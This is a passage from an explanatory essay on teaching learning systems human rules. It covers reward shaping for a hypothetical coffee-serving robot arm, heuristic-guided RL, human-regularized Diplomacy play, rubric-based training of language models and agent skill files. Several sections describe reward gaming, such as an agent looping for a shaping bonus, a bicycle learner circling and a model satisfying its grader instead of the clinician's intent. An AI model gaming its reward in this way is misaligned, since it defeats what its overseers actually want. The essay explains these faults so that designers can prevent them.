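Comments, advice and takeovers all teach a way of acting without the reason for it. An arm that copies its owner's corrections will probably keep making the detour after she takes the laptop away. A TAMER arm might do better if it measures distance from the laptop, because it can then adjust its prediction of her approval when the laptop moves. But after she fits the steadier motor, it would still predict that she wants the detour, because her approval already included a judgement about the risk of spills.

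An arm that learns from results, like HIL-SERL, could make the opposite mistake. Suppose its classifier checks only that the cup has arrived. If the route over the laptop takes 100 steps and the detour takes 180, the values above are 0.37 for the laptop route and 0.16 for the detour. Even if one trip in fifty over the laptop fails because of a spill, that route is still worth 0.36. The owner's corrections show the arm that the detour works, but the reward doesn't reflect why the shorter route is worse. With enough practice, the arm may learn to take the shorter route despite her corrections.

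The engineer could prevent this by having the classifier count any path over the laptop as a failure. But someone has to realise that the laptop was the reason, and add that an empty cup doesn't matter.

Robots can handle changes their designers prepared them for. Luo and colleagues started each attempt from a different position and described the robot's movements relative to its starting point, so the robot could still succeed if the object moved. Frazier and Riedl turned their Minecraft map by 90 degrees after training. The goal stayed the same, but the learner that repeated its advice still needed more training to recover. It took fewer than 40 further attempts, compared with the 250 it had originally trained for.

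A short period of retraining is often acceptable. If it takes two minutes to teach a behaviour, as it did with the TurtleBot, the owner can correct the arm again whenever she rearranges her desk. This works less well when she is out of the room or when the first mistake ruins the laptop. For dangerous tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which a person blocks catastrophic actions and the machine learns from the blocks, but it can learn even less about the person's reasons from a block than from a correction.

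The easiest improvement may be to ask for the reason at the time, as the researchers did when they asked people which feature had decided their choice between two simulated drives. Suppose the owner takes over 30 times in an hour and gives a one-word reason each time, saying "laptop" 24 times and "fast" six times. The engineer then knows that the classifier should check for laptops and speed.

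## Combining a rule of thumb with the goal

Even when the engineer knows why the owner keeps correcting the arm, she has to decide where to put the rule. She wants it to speed up learning without becoming the goal. If she adds it to the reward, the arm may pursue it for its own sake, as it did when praise for swinging away from the laptop taught it to swing back and forth. If she leaves it out, the arm has to learn by spilling coffee, even though its owner could have told it the rule.

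### Extra rewards that cancel out

In another invented example, the arm moves from a start to a subgoal beside the laptop, then along a corridor between piles of paper, and finally to the goal. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. The discount γ is 0.9. The engineer knows that the good route passes through the subgoal, so she adds 3 points each time the arm enters it. The arm can finish, or it can move between the start and the subgoal forever:

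- Finish: 3 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 11.1
- Loop: 3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + ... = 3/(1 − 0.81) = 15.8

Looping therefore earns more reward than delivering. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe the same fault in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which they trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides.

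The slides explain a paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which traced such faults to the form of the extra reward. Their alternative is *potential-based shaping*. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, as a rough idea of how promising the state is. When the arm moves from s to s′, it receives an extra

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

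Suppose the subgoal has a potential of 3 and every other state has a potential of 0. Entering the subgoal adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the reward, and leaving it in either direction subtracts 3. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

- Finish: 2.7 − 2.7 + 8.1 = 8.1
- Loop: 2.7 − 2.7 + 0.81 × (2.7 − 2.7) + ... = 0

The arm would earn exactly these totals with no hint at all. The same thing happens on any path through states s0, s1, s2 and so on, where the extra rewards add up to

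[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + ...

Every potential along the way appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so after n steps only γⁿΦ(sn) − Φ(s0) is left. On an endless path γⁿ approaches zero, and the total is −Φ(s0), which depends only on where the arm started. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every route from the same start by the same amount, and the best route stays the best. Klassen's slides give the proof in terms of Q, the value of an action. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so it doesn't change their order. This is true whatever policy the arm follows, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

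If trips can end, every end state must have a potential of zero, as Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Suppose delivery earned only 2 points and the arm could also end a trip by parking at the subgoal. If the parked state had a potential of 3, parking would leave an uncancelled leftover term of 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 points, more than the 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 for delivering.

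*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also proves that, apart from simple rescaling, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best unless the designer can assume more about the environment. Even a bonus that the arm can collect only once can do this. Suppose the arm could skip the subgoal and deliver in two steps. The short route would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the route through the subgoal 8.1, but a single bonus of 3 would raise the longer route to 11.1. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives the same warning about bonuses written by a language model, and adds that a bonus given at every step can reward the machine for taking longer.

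### Why a safe hint can still be slow

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but it doesn't cover how quickly the arm finds that policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from useful states.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains both the safety and the delay. Wiewiora considered learners that keep a table of Q-values, one for each action in each state. He proved that shaping has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the starting values and giving no extra reward. Given the same experiences, a learner with shaping and a learner with the adjusted starting values make the same updates, and they behave identically under almost all the usual ways of choosing actions.

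In the example, the arm would begin by valuing both moves out of the subgoal at 3. The first time it moved there from the start, its estimate for that move would rise towards 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, although it had received no reward, so it would be likely to return. If the subgoal turned out to be a dead end, more visits would bring the estimate down. A wrong potential is therefore a wrong first guess that practice corrects, though this can take a long time. Wiewiora cites results in which the time a learner needs to first reach a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if its starting values are too low. The time grows much more slowly with optimistic starting values in a predictable environment.

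The ideal potential is the true value of each state, because the learner then needs to look only one step ahead. Ng and colleagues tried to approximate it on a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The learner lost 1 point per step, and each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the number of squares still to go, divided by 0.8. With this potential, a move towards the goal scores about 0 on average, because the bonus for getting closer offsets the lost point, while a move away scores about -2. The learner can therefore tell good moves from bad ones immediately, without first reaching the goal.

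They treated subgoals in a similar way on a grid where the learner had to collect four flags in order. If the whole trip takes about 40 steps, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The paper reports that both kinds of potential substantially reduced learning time.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding the same constant to every potential can change how well the hint works in practice, even though it doesn't change the designer's preferences among states. With γ at 0.9, moving from a state with potential 3 to a better one at 3.2 earns 0.9 × 3.2 − 3 = −0.12, so the agent is penalized for progress. Subtracting 4 from both potentials raises the reward to 0.9 × (−0.8) + 1 = 0.28. This fix is incomplete, because staying in the first state, now at −1, earns 0.1.

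*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with shaping of this kind than with ordinary bonuses. But the results depended much less on how the engineers scaled the terms, which could save them a lot of tuning.

Someone also has to supply the potential. Müller and Kudenko used a small vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. They showed it pairs of images from simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer, and asked which was closer to the goal. They then trained a neural network to learn potentials from the answers, using the noisy-choice formula. They kept the potentials below 0.9 and set the reward for reaching the goal at 1, so the reward for the last step was always at least 0.1. They report faster learning, even though a small model mislabels more pairs than a large one. They argue that the errors are acceptable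 because a wrong label slows learning somewhat but can't change which policy is best.

Ordinary bonuses can work well too. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) asked people to mark actions and screens in two Atari games as good or bad. Several neural networks learned to predict the marks, and when the networks largely agreed, the learner earned an extra point for choosing the action they rated best. It scored about 180 in Bowling, compared with about 150 for a human expert, and matched an expert in Skiing. The bonus for actions doesn't cancel out, so no theorem guarded against the learner collecting bonuses instead of playing, but the games' own scores would have revealed this.

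Cancelling out is a drawback if the owner's rule contains something the reward lacks. If the reward counts only quick deliveries, the effect of a low potential above the laptop will wear off with practice, just as the effect of the owner's corrections could. The engineer has to make the reward penalise damage to the laptop, and use the potential only for advice on how to earn that reward. Potential-based shaping also can't replace the variety bonus that helped the forgetful bird find worms, because that bonus worked by permanently changing the bird's behaviour.

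### Replacing part of the future with a guess

A shaped reward still leaves the arm to plan as far ahead as before. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use a guess about the future to shorten the planning as well. Their method, HuRL, makes two changes:

new reward = r + (1 − λ) γ h(s′)

new discount = λγ

Here h(s′) is a guess at the total future reward from the next state, and λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. Setting λ = 1 leaves the original problem unchanged, while at λ = 0 the learner looks only one step ahead and uses the guess for everything after that.

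A learner with discount γ looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Multiplying that discount by a λ of 0.9 lowers it to 0.891, so the learner looks ahead only 1/0.109, or about 9 steps, and relies on the guess for anything later.

In the earlier example, where γ is 0.9, the true values are 8.1 at the start, 9 at the subgoal and 10 in the corridor. With these values, an arm at the subgoal can compare 0.9 × 10 = 9 for moving on with 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 for going back, and choose correctly without planning further. If the engineer guesses that the start is worth 15 but gets the other values right, the arm's value for going back is 0.9 × (λ × 8.1 + (1 − λ) × 15).

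| λ | Moving on | Going back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 10.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 9 | 7.3 |

The bad guess sends the arm backwards at the two lower settings and does no harm at the two higher ones.

Cheng and colleagues divide the gap between the learner's results and the best possible results into *regret*, which comes from solving the shortened problem imperfectly, and *bias*, which comes from solving it instead of the real one. Regret is usually smaller when the horizon is short, because the learner needs fewer samples to overcome the noise. Lowering λ reduces the regret that remains after a given amount of practice but leaves the learner more exposed to a bad guess. The right balance in this bias-variance tradeoff depends on how much practice the learner can get.

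The guarantee for imperfect guesses is weak. If every guess is within ε of the true value, the bias can be as large as

((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))² × ε

With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, this is 119ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state can be worth more than 100 points, and an agent could lose about 12 points from guesses that are wrong by only 0.1. That is the worst case, but it gives engineers a reason to prefer guesses with a safer kind of error.

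Cheng and colleagues call a guess *improvable* if every state has at least one action that lives up to it:

highest value of r + γ h(s′) ≥ h(s)

The guess of 15 for the start fails this test because the best move, which leads to the subgoal, is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A guess of 5 passes. An improvable guess never exceeds what the learner could achieve in the shortened problem, which removes one of the two sources of bias, but guessing too low along the best route can still cause bias. Designers should therefore err on the low side, especially for states they know little about, but be as accurate as they can along the route the arm should take.

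Optimistic starting values still help because practice soon corrects them. HuRL instead gives the guess as a reward on every visit, so an arm that returns to the overrated start gets the bonus each time. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise λ towards 1 during training, so that the guess matters less as the learner gains experience.

The guess doesn't have to come from a good policy. In a small test with ten states arranged in a row, the best policy was to always move right. Values calculated from random movement were a better guide than values from a short-sighted policy because they followed the same trend as the true values, even though random movement earned less reward.

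In simulated robot tasks, HuRL learned faster than a standard algorithm. In one task, the robot had to reach a target and lost a point at every step until it arrived. The engineers based their guess on the robot's distance from the target. The standard algorithm did poorly on this task, with or without potential-based shaping, while HuRL soon reached the best performance. In four other tasks, the guesses came from data recorded by earlier policies. HuRL again learned faster, although the gain was minor in one task, and in another HuRL may have settled on a worse solution.

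Potential-based shaping did worse than no hint at all in these tests. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to changes in the scale of the rewards, which disrupted the algorithm. They tuned the algorithm on the original reward and then tuned HuRL's mixing weights, but they describe no similar tuning of the potentials. Since even shifting the potentials by a constant can affect the results, the comparison may exaggerate HuRL's advantage.

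### Staying close to how people play

A hint can also describe what people usually do, and the designer can penalise the machine for doing otherwise. This is most useful when the machine has to work with people whose habits it could not discover on its own.

Suppose two robots train as waiters in a simulated café, where they practise passing each other in a narrow corridor. They settle on passing on the left and never collide. Passing on the right would have worked just as well, so nothing in their training favours the side that people use. If the waiters in the real café pass on the right, the robots will walk into them no matter how long they trained.

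AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem, because Go is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. With suitable methods, self-play in such games leads towards a strategy that won't lose on average against any opponent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is about Diplomacy, a game without that guarantee. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all move at once, and one player's unit can support another's, so cooperation is almost essential. In the no-press version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

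The researchers' planner gives each possible policy a score:

score = expected result − c × Σ π log(π/τ)

Here π is the probability the policy gives a move, τ is the probability a network trained on human games gives it, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is zero if the policy matches human play and grows as the two diverge. If the expected results are fixed, the best policy plays each move with probability proportional to τ × exp(Q/c), where Q is the move's expected result.

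In a hypothetical position, people support a neighbour 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and attacking would raise the final result by 0.1. If c is 0.1, the odds of attacking are (0.1/0.9) × exp(1), which gives a probability of 23%. If c is 0.01, the probability is over 99.9%.

Bakhtin and colleagues used several values of c at once. Their program, Diplodocus, plans as though each player could be one of several types, some closer to human habits and others more focused on winning. In the games they report, it chose its own moves with c at 0.0001, except on the first turn. The penalty therefore hardly restrained its own moves during play, but it kept its predictions of other players realistic.

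Researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs, DORA and BRBot, in 200 games against 62 people. DORA had learned entirely from self-play, and BRBot had learned the best replies to a model that imitates people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. An equal share of the score among the seven players would be about 14%.

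| Player | Games | Average score | Rank among the 43 who played at least five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 13 | 25% | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are between 3 and 6 percentage points. Bakhtin and colleagues accept that the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even clearly better than BRBot. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early by mistake. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger, and it fits the explanation about conventions. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

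### Constraints, priors and fading hints

An engineer can enforce a rule absolutely, treat it as a preference that evidence can outweigh, or give it less weight as the machine gains experience. Suppose the owner's rule is to keep the cup at least 20 centimetres from the laptop. The rule was good with the old motor, but with the steadier one the detour loses about half a point more per trip than the direct route.

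A *hard constraint* removes every forbidden movement from the arm's choices. The arm will keep taking the detour for years because it never tries the direct route and so never gathers evidence against the rule. If the owner pushes her desk against a wall and the only remaining route passes the laptop, the arm can't deliver at all. The engineer would notice failed deliveries but could easily miss the half point lost each day to the detour. She can record how often the constraint blocks the movement the arm would otherwise have chosen, then test the most frequent cases with a cup of water and an old laptop.

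A constraint can also be too loose. If 20 centimetres isn't enough, the arm may still travel at 21 because that is the shortest route allowed. Many trips right at the limit suggest that the exact number matters and someone should check it. Constraints suit rules whose violation would be disastrous, since even one violation could do more harm than years of detours.

A *soft prior*, such as the penalty in Diplomacy or a trainer's comments in policy shaping, makes the usual behaviour more likely without requiring it. Suppose the arm's prior gives the detour a 90% probability. After the motor changes, the arm can still learn that the direct route is half a point better. It takes that route only 16% of the time if the penalty weight c is 1, but 95% of the time if c is 0.1. A wrong prior therefore does lasting damage when the penalty is strong or the benefit of departing from the usual behaviour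 is small. If the prior gives a movement zero probability, no amount of evidence can make the arm choose it, so the prior should give every acceptable movement some probability.

The engineer can look for situations where the arm keeps getting a large penalty, because there its experience conflicts with the prior. She can also retrain it with a smaller c and see whether the results improve. But the reward has to measure what she cares about. In the café corridor, two robots lose no reward by abandoning the human convention, so their scores would make the prior look useless when it isn't.

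*Fading hints* include HuRL's guess, as long as λ rises to 1. Advice about actions can fade too. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that researchers devised a way to turn any such advice into a potential, but others later showed that the conversion could change the best policy. The critics' method, PIES, keeps the advice as an ordinary bonus and gradually reduces that bonus to zero by the end of training.

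If a fading rule is wrong, the arm learns slowly at first and may do some damage, but it can recover once the rule is gone if it still has time to practise. The engineer can detect the problem by training a second arm without the rule and comparing the two arms' progress. If performance rises sharply as the rule fades, the rule was probably slowing the arm's learning. If performance falls and stays low, the arm was still depending on the rule.

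How fast to remove a hint is an open question. Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and concludes that researchers don't yet understand how the speed of such changes affects the stability of learning. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, the best schedule kept λ close to 0.95 throughout, and fixed values above 0.98 did worse. The guess helped most there when it hardly faded, so the final policy could still have inherited its errors.

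When a hint fades during training, a good rule can also be lost. Bakhtin and colleagues tested a program called DNVI, which began with networks trained on human games and then learned by self-play. Nothing kept it close to human play, and it drifted further away as training continued. Against a mixed group of other programs, its average score was 15%, compared with 13% for DORA, which did not start from human games, and 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. The researchers detected the drift by repeatedly checking how well each program predicted moves from human games it had not trained on.

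The coffee arm needs a similar check. After the hint fades, the engineer can count how often the arm breaks the old rule and show those trips to the owner. She may be happy for the arm to pass over the laptop now that it has a steadier motor. But if it has also started reaching across visitors' faces, its reward will be as high as ever, and only she can tell the engineer that the rule should have stayed.

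## Writing rules down for language models

An engineer has to turn an owner's rule into a penalty, a potential or a constraint before a robot arm can use it. A language model can use the rule as written, but someone still has to decide where to put it.

Suppose a clinic runs an online assistant that answers health questions, and one of its doctors writes the rule, "If this could be an emergency, name the warning sign." The developers could add the rule to the assistant's instructions, so that the model reads it before every answer. They could use it as a principle in training, so that the model names warning signs even when the rule isn't in its instructions. Or they could give it to a grader as a criterion and train the model on the grader's scores, in which case the model may never see the rule.

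| Use of the rule | When it has its effect | How to change it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction read while working | Whenever the model reads it | Edit the text | The model doesn't find it, or it doesn't suit the task |
| Principle learned in training | In every answer after training | Train the model again | The model learns it only partly, and nobody can tell by reading the text |
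| Criterion for grading | During training, through the scores | Rewrite it and train again | The model learns to satisfy the grader instead of the doctor |

Developers often use the same rule in more than one way. Success in one use is weak evidence of success in the others, because a model that follows an instruction perfectly may learn little from it in training.

### From constitutions to rubrics

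In 2022, Bai and colleagues introduced Constitutional AI, a method for training language models with written principles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) credits it with pioneering the use of explicit principles to guide feedback from an AI system. The AI system uses the principles to critique the model's answers or choose between them, and this feedback is used to update the model. In 2024, Mu and colleagues showed with Rule Based Rewards that written rules could supply the reward directly, for example to make a model safer. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced the same year, also applied one fixed set of principles to every request.

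Researchers then began to use separate criteria for each question. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often with weights, for grading an answer. Gunjal and colleagues generated rubrics from reference answers, and Viswanathan and colleagues wrote checklists based on how candidate answers had failed. Other researchers now revise the criteria during training, as the model improves and its mistakes change.

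Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object at different levels of detail. A constitution is written before anyone has seen the question, and it describes qualities to look for in any answer, such as honesty. A rubric lists what to look for in answers to a particular question, such as whether the assistant asks the patient's age before suggesting a dose.

Unlike the plain comparisons used in ordinary RLHF, rubrics also give a separate result for each criterion, so developers can see which one the model keeps missing.

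### How rubric-based training works

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. **Write the criteria.** Experts or a language model list what a good answer to a question should contain, and give each criterion a weight.
2. **Collect answers.** The model in training writes several answers to the same question.
3. **Grade them.** A second language model reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion.
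4. **Combine the verdicts.** A formula turns them into a single reward.
5. **Update the model.** Training makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and answers that scored below it less likely.

The standard formula is a weighted sum, like the reward for the robot arm:

r = w1 s1 + w2 s2 + ... + wK sK

Here, s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, w is the criterion's weight, and K is the number of criteria. Developers usually divide the result by the total of the positive weights, so a perfect answer scores 1. They often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, much as the Diplomacy program's planner did for moving away from human play.

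The grader is usually a model because there are so many verdicts to give. In *CoCA*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained for 400 steps, each with 64 questions and eight answers per question. That makes 204,800 answers, and if each rubric had ten criteria, the grader would have to give about two million verdicts.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes grading software whose criteria can be yes-or-no questions, ordered levels such as a rating from 1 to 5, or unordered categories. The software also allows negative weights for faults and lets the grader answer that it can't assess a criterion. By default, it sends each criterion to the grader separately, so that a good impression on one is less likely to affect the verdict on another.

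The form of a criterion affects how to read the grader's verdicts. In a test on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, the grader matched the reference label for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, 87% of the time. On four criteria with ordered levels, it chose the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. The test had only one yes-or-no criterion, so the difference might be due to the subject rather than the format. Even so, a clinic checking whether an answer names a warning sign has little reason to use a five-point scale.

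Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 on grading when they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow complicated instructions. Each prompt had about seven expert-curated criteria. On 81 prompts kept out of training, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and it still failed some about content and facts.

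The true gain may be smaller, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten versions of the model. When they generated new answers and used a different grader, the gain was 0.023, which could be due to chance.

### What a single score leaves out

Suppose the clinic's rubric for a question about a child's fever has three criteria, again invented. Naming the emergency sign is worth 5 points, asking the patient's age is worth 3, and using plain language is worth 2. The model writes four answers:

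| Answer | Names the sign (5) | Asks the age (3) | Plain language (2) | Score out of 10 | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | 5 | 0 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 | +0.5 |
| D | No | No | No | 0 | −0.5 |

Answers A and B have opposite strengths but the same score. Both scores are exactly average, so neither answer contributes to the update, and the model doesn't learn that it should name the sign, as A did and B did not.

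Standard training also loses information when the scores differ, because it applies an answer's result to every word in it. If a good answer contains one sentence of jargon, the jargon becomes more likely too. Zhu and colleagues found such a conflict in 54.6% of medical answers and 50.4% of scientific ones, where the overall score was on one side of the group's average and the score on at least one criterion was on the other.

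#### Giving credit to the right words

CoCA, published in October 2026, first works out a separate credit for each criterion:

credit = w × (s − average s in the group) / total weight

In the example, half of the answers meet each criterion. Answer A gets 5 × (1 − 0.5)/10 = +0.25 for naming the sign, −0.15 for not asking the age and −0.10 for its jargon. These scores still add up to zero, but CoCA doesn't apply the total to every word.

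CoCA instead estimates which words each criterion concerns. At each point in the answer, the model predicts the next word twice, once given the criterion and once without it. CoCA assigns a larger share of the credit or blame where the two predictions differ most. The shares average 1, so the total stays the same. To save computing time, CoCA does this only for the two criteria with the largest credits and spreads the credit for the others evenly over the answer.

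Suppose a word in the sentence about the emergency sign has a share of 2 for the first criterion and 0.5 for the second. Its result is 2 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.10 = +0.325, so training makes it more likely. At the point where the model should have asked the child's age, the shares might be reversed, giving 0.5 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.15 − 0.10 = −0.275, so training makes the model less likely to carry on without asking.

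Zhu and colleagues tested CoCA on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, using four medical and three scientific benchmarks. The average score was 55.3% before training, 60.3% after standard rubric training and 64.5% after training with CoCA. In medicine, the model trained with CoCA met 46.3% of the criteria that the original model had missed, compared with 36.7% under standard training. It failed 8.6% of the criteria that the original model had met, compared with 10.8% under standard training.

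A further test supports the explanation. When the researchers kept the same shares of credit but shuffled them among the words of each answer, the average fell to 53.1%, below the untrained model's, so it matters a great deal which words get the credit. However, the researchers chose different settings for medicine and science, picking the values that gave the highest average scores, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

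The same study compared learning from a grader with learning from a written rule. One method trained the model, without the rubric, to match the predictions it made after reading the rubric. The average score fell from 55.3% to 50.4%. A model may write better answers after reading a rubric, but training another model to imitate its word choices doesn't necessarily teach that model to meet the criteria, because this method doesn't measure whether an answer meets them.

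#### Estimating quality from the pattern

Rubric Response Theory (RRT), from September 2026, borrows a method from school examinations. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat each criterion as an exam question and the verdicts as evidence about an answer's overall quality, z. The probability that the answer meets a criterion is

P = Φ(a × (z − b))

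In this formula, b is the criterion's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into a probability of 0.5, 1 into 0.84 and −1 into 0.16. A small network predicts a and b from the question and the criterion's wording, and training keeps adjusting these predictions. RRT then assumes that most answers are near average in quality, finds the quality that best explains all the verdicts together, and uses it as the reward.

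Suppose that naming the sign is hard (b = 1), asking the age is of middling difficulty (b = 0) and plain language is easy (b = −1). With quality starting from a standard normal distribution, the two tied answers now get different rewards:

| Discrimination | Answer A: names the sign only | Answer B: does the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all criteria (a = 1) | −0.25 | +0.34 |
| Twice as high for naming the sign (a = 2) | +0.41 | +0.36 |

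In the first row, A's success looks like a fluke because it failed two easier criteria. In the second, naming the sign is strong enough evidence of quality to put A slightly ahead.

This calculation doesn't use the doctor's weights. RRT measures how much a verdict indicates about quality, whereas she gave the emergency sign 5 points because missing it could cost a life. If good and bad answers name the sign about equally often, RRT will give that criterion little influence. The method also assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which may not hold when a rubric contains trade-offs, such as between thoroughness and brevity. A clinic could leave the most serious criterion out of the calculation and make it a separate requirement.

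Replacing the weights did no harm on average. On Qwen3.5-4B, RRT beat standard training by 1.7 percentage points across four datasets, both in the share of criteria met and in the weighted score. On difficult medical and scientific criteria, it gained 2.8 to 5.6 points. But RRT was 0.2 points behind standard training on Qwen3.5-2B and only 0.1 points ahead on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yazdani and colleagues ran each training condition only once, so luck could explain part of the gain on Qwen3.5-4B.

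The reduction in grading may be the more useful result. Between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in a group, so judging all of them separately is often unnecessary. RRT picks the criteria that should reveal most about the current answers, as an adaptive exam picks its next question. With half of the criteria judged, its average score stayed within 0.1 points of standard training with all of them judged. On the medical and scientific datasets, partial grading cut the time per RRT training step by 23.5% to 28.7% compared with full grading.

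CoCA gained 4.2 points and RRT gained 1.7, but on different models and tests, so these results don't show which method is better. The choice may depend on the rubric. CoCA keeps the experts' weights, so it suits rubrics whose weights are meaningful. RRT makes more sense when the weights are rough guesses or every criterion is worth one point.

### Who writes the criteria

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, one of the medical benchmarks in the CoCA study. Experienced AI researchers wrote 931 criteria for 65 questions in ResearcherBench, which tests systems that search and summarise research. They weighted each criterion from 1 (a nice addition) to 3 (a core finding). An expert can write 14 criteria for one question in a reasonable time, but training may require rubrics for thousands of questions, so developers often have a language model write them.

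A generated rubric can still contain expert knowledge. Gunjal and colleagues started from reference answers, so their criteria could draw on what an expert had already written. Viswanathan and colleagues started from faults in candidate answers, which can reveal mistakes that no expert thought to list. But criteria based on a reference answer can't easily include what the expert took for granted, and a list of observed faults omits any unnoticed fault that all the candidates share.

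Few experts can say exactly why one criterion deserves a weight of 5 points and another 3. Rao and Callison-Burch recovered missing weights for four college chemistry questions by fitting a formula to the marks that teaching assistants had given, as in policy capturing. For three of the questions, the weights were close to whole numbers and accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in marks, so the assistants had evidently been adding up points. A doctor's overall opinion of an answer is unlikely to fit a formula so closely.

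Neither the RRT study nor the CoCA study compared rubrics written by different authors. Their gains come from making better use of the verdicts, so they don't show whether expert-written criteria would train a better model than generated ones.

### Giving agents written know-how

Agents that use a computer can read instructions from a file while they work. A *skill* is a folder of such instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or examples. A clinic might write a skill for turning laboratory results into a letter for patients.

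*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills help agents. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and office work. Contributors wrote the skills from public sources or their own experience. The skills could explain how to handle a class of problems but could not contain the answer to a particular task. Automatic tests checked the agents' work.

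The researchers ran each task with and without its skills, three times each, in 18 configurations. A configuration is a language model together with its *harness*, the software that gives it access to files and tools. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 configurations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The gain depended on the harness as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and 11.1 in another called OpenHands.

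Skills helped most with specialised procedures. The average gain was 28.8 points in natural science, compared with 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, where models probably know more of the methods already. On one task, detecting intrusions into a computer network, the success rate rose from zero to 81.5%.

The average probably overstates how much a skill would help on a typical task, because the researchers excluded tasks from the benchmark if skills made no measurable difference. They also note that skills give an agent more text to read, and they did not test irrelevant text of the same length. The extra text is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the gains on particular tasks were large.

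#### Short rules with clear limits

The longest guidance helped least. Compact skills added 19.0 points, standard-length ones 21.5, detailed ones 14.5, and the most comprehensive only 0.7. Tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1. These comparisons are between different tasks, so hard tasks might need longer instructions, which could explain the smaller gains. Still, a clinic that wants its agent to write good letters has little reason to start by giving it the whole staff manual.

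Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues examined the records and found that a skill had sometimes prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replaced a better method the agent would have used by itself, or led the agent to a tool it couldn't fix when something went wrong. In all these cases the skill described one correct method without specifying when to use it or what to do if it failed. The expert systems of the 1980s had the same fault. The researchers propose that each skill should list the resources it is expected to use, the limits of its use and a simpler alternative.

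An agent also has to find the right skill. This was rarely the main problem in SkillsBench, where each task came with its own small set. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested 84 of those tasks under less helpful conditions, including a search through 34,000 skills. It reports that performance fell substantially when agents had to choose skills for themselves and separate them from irrelevant ones, even though the right skills were available.

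#### Guidance that models write for themselves

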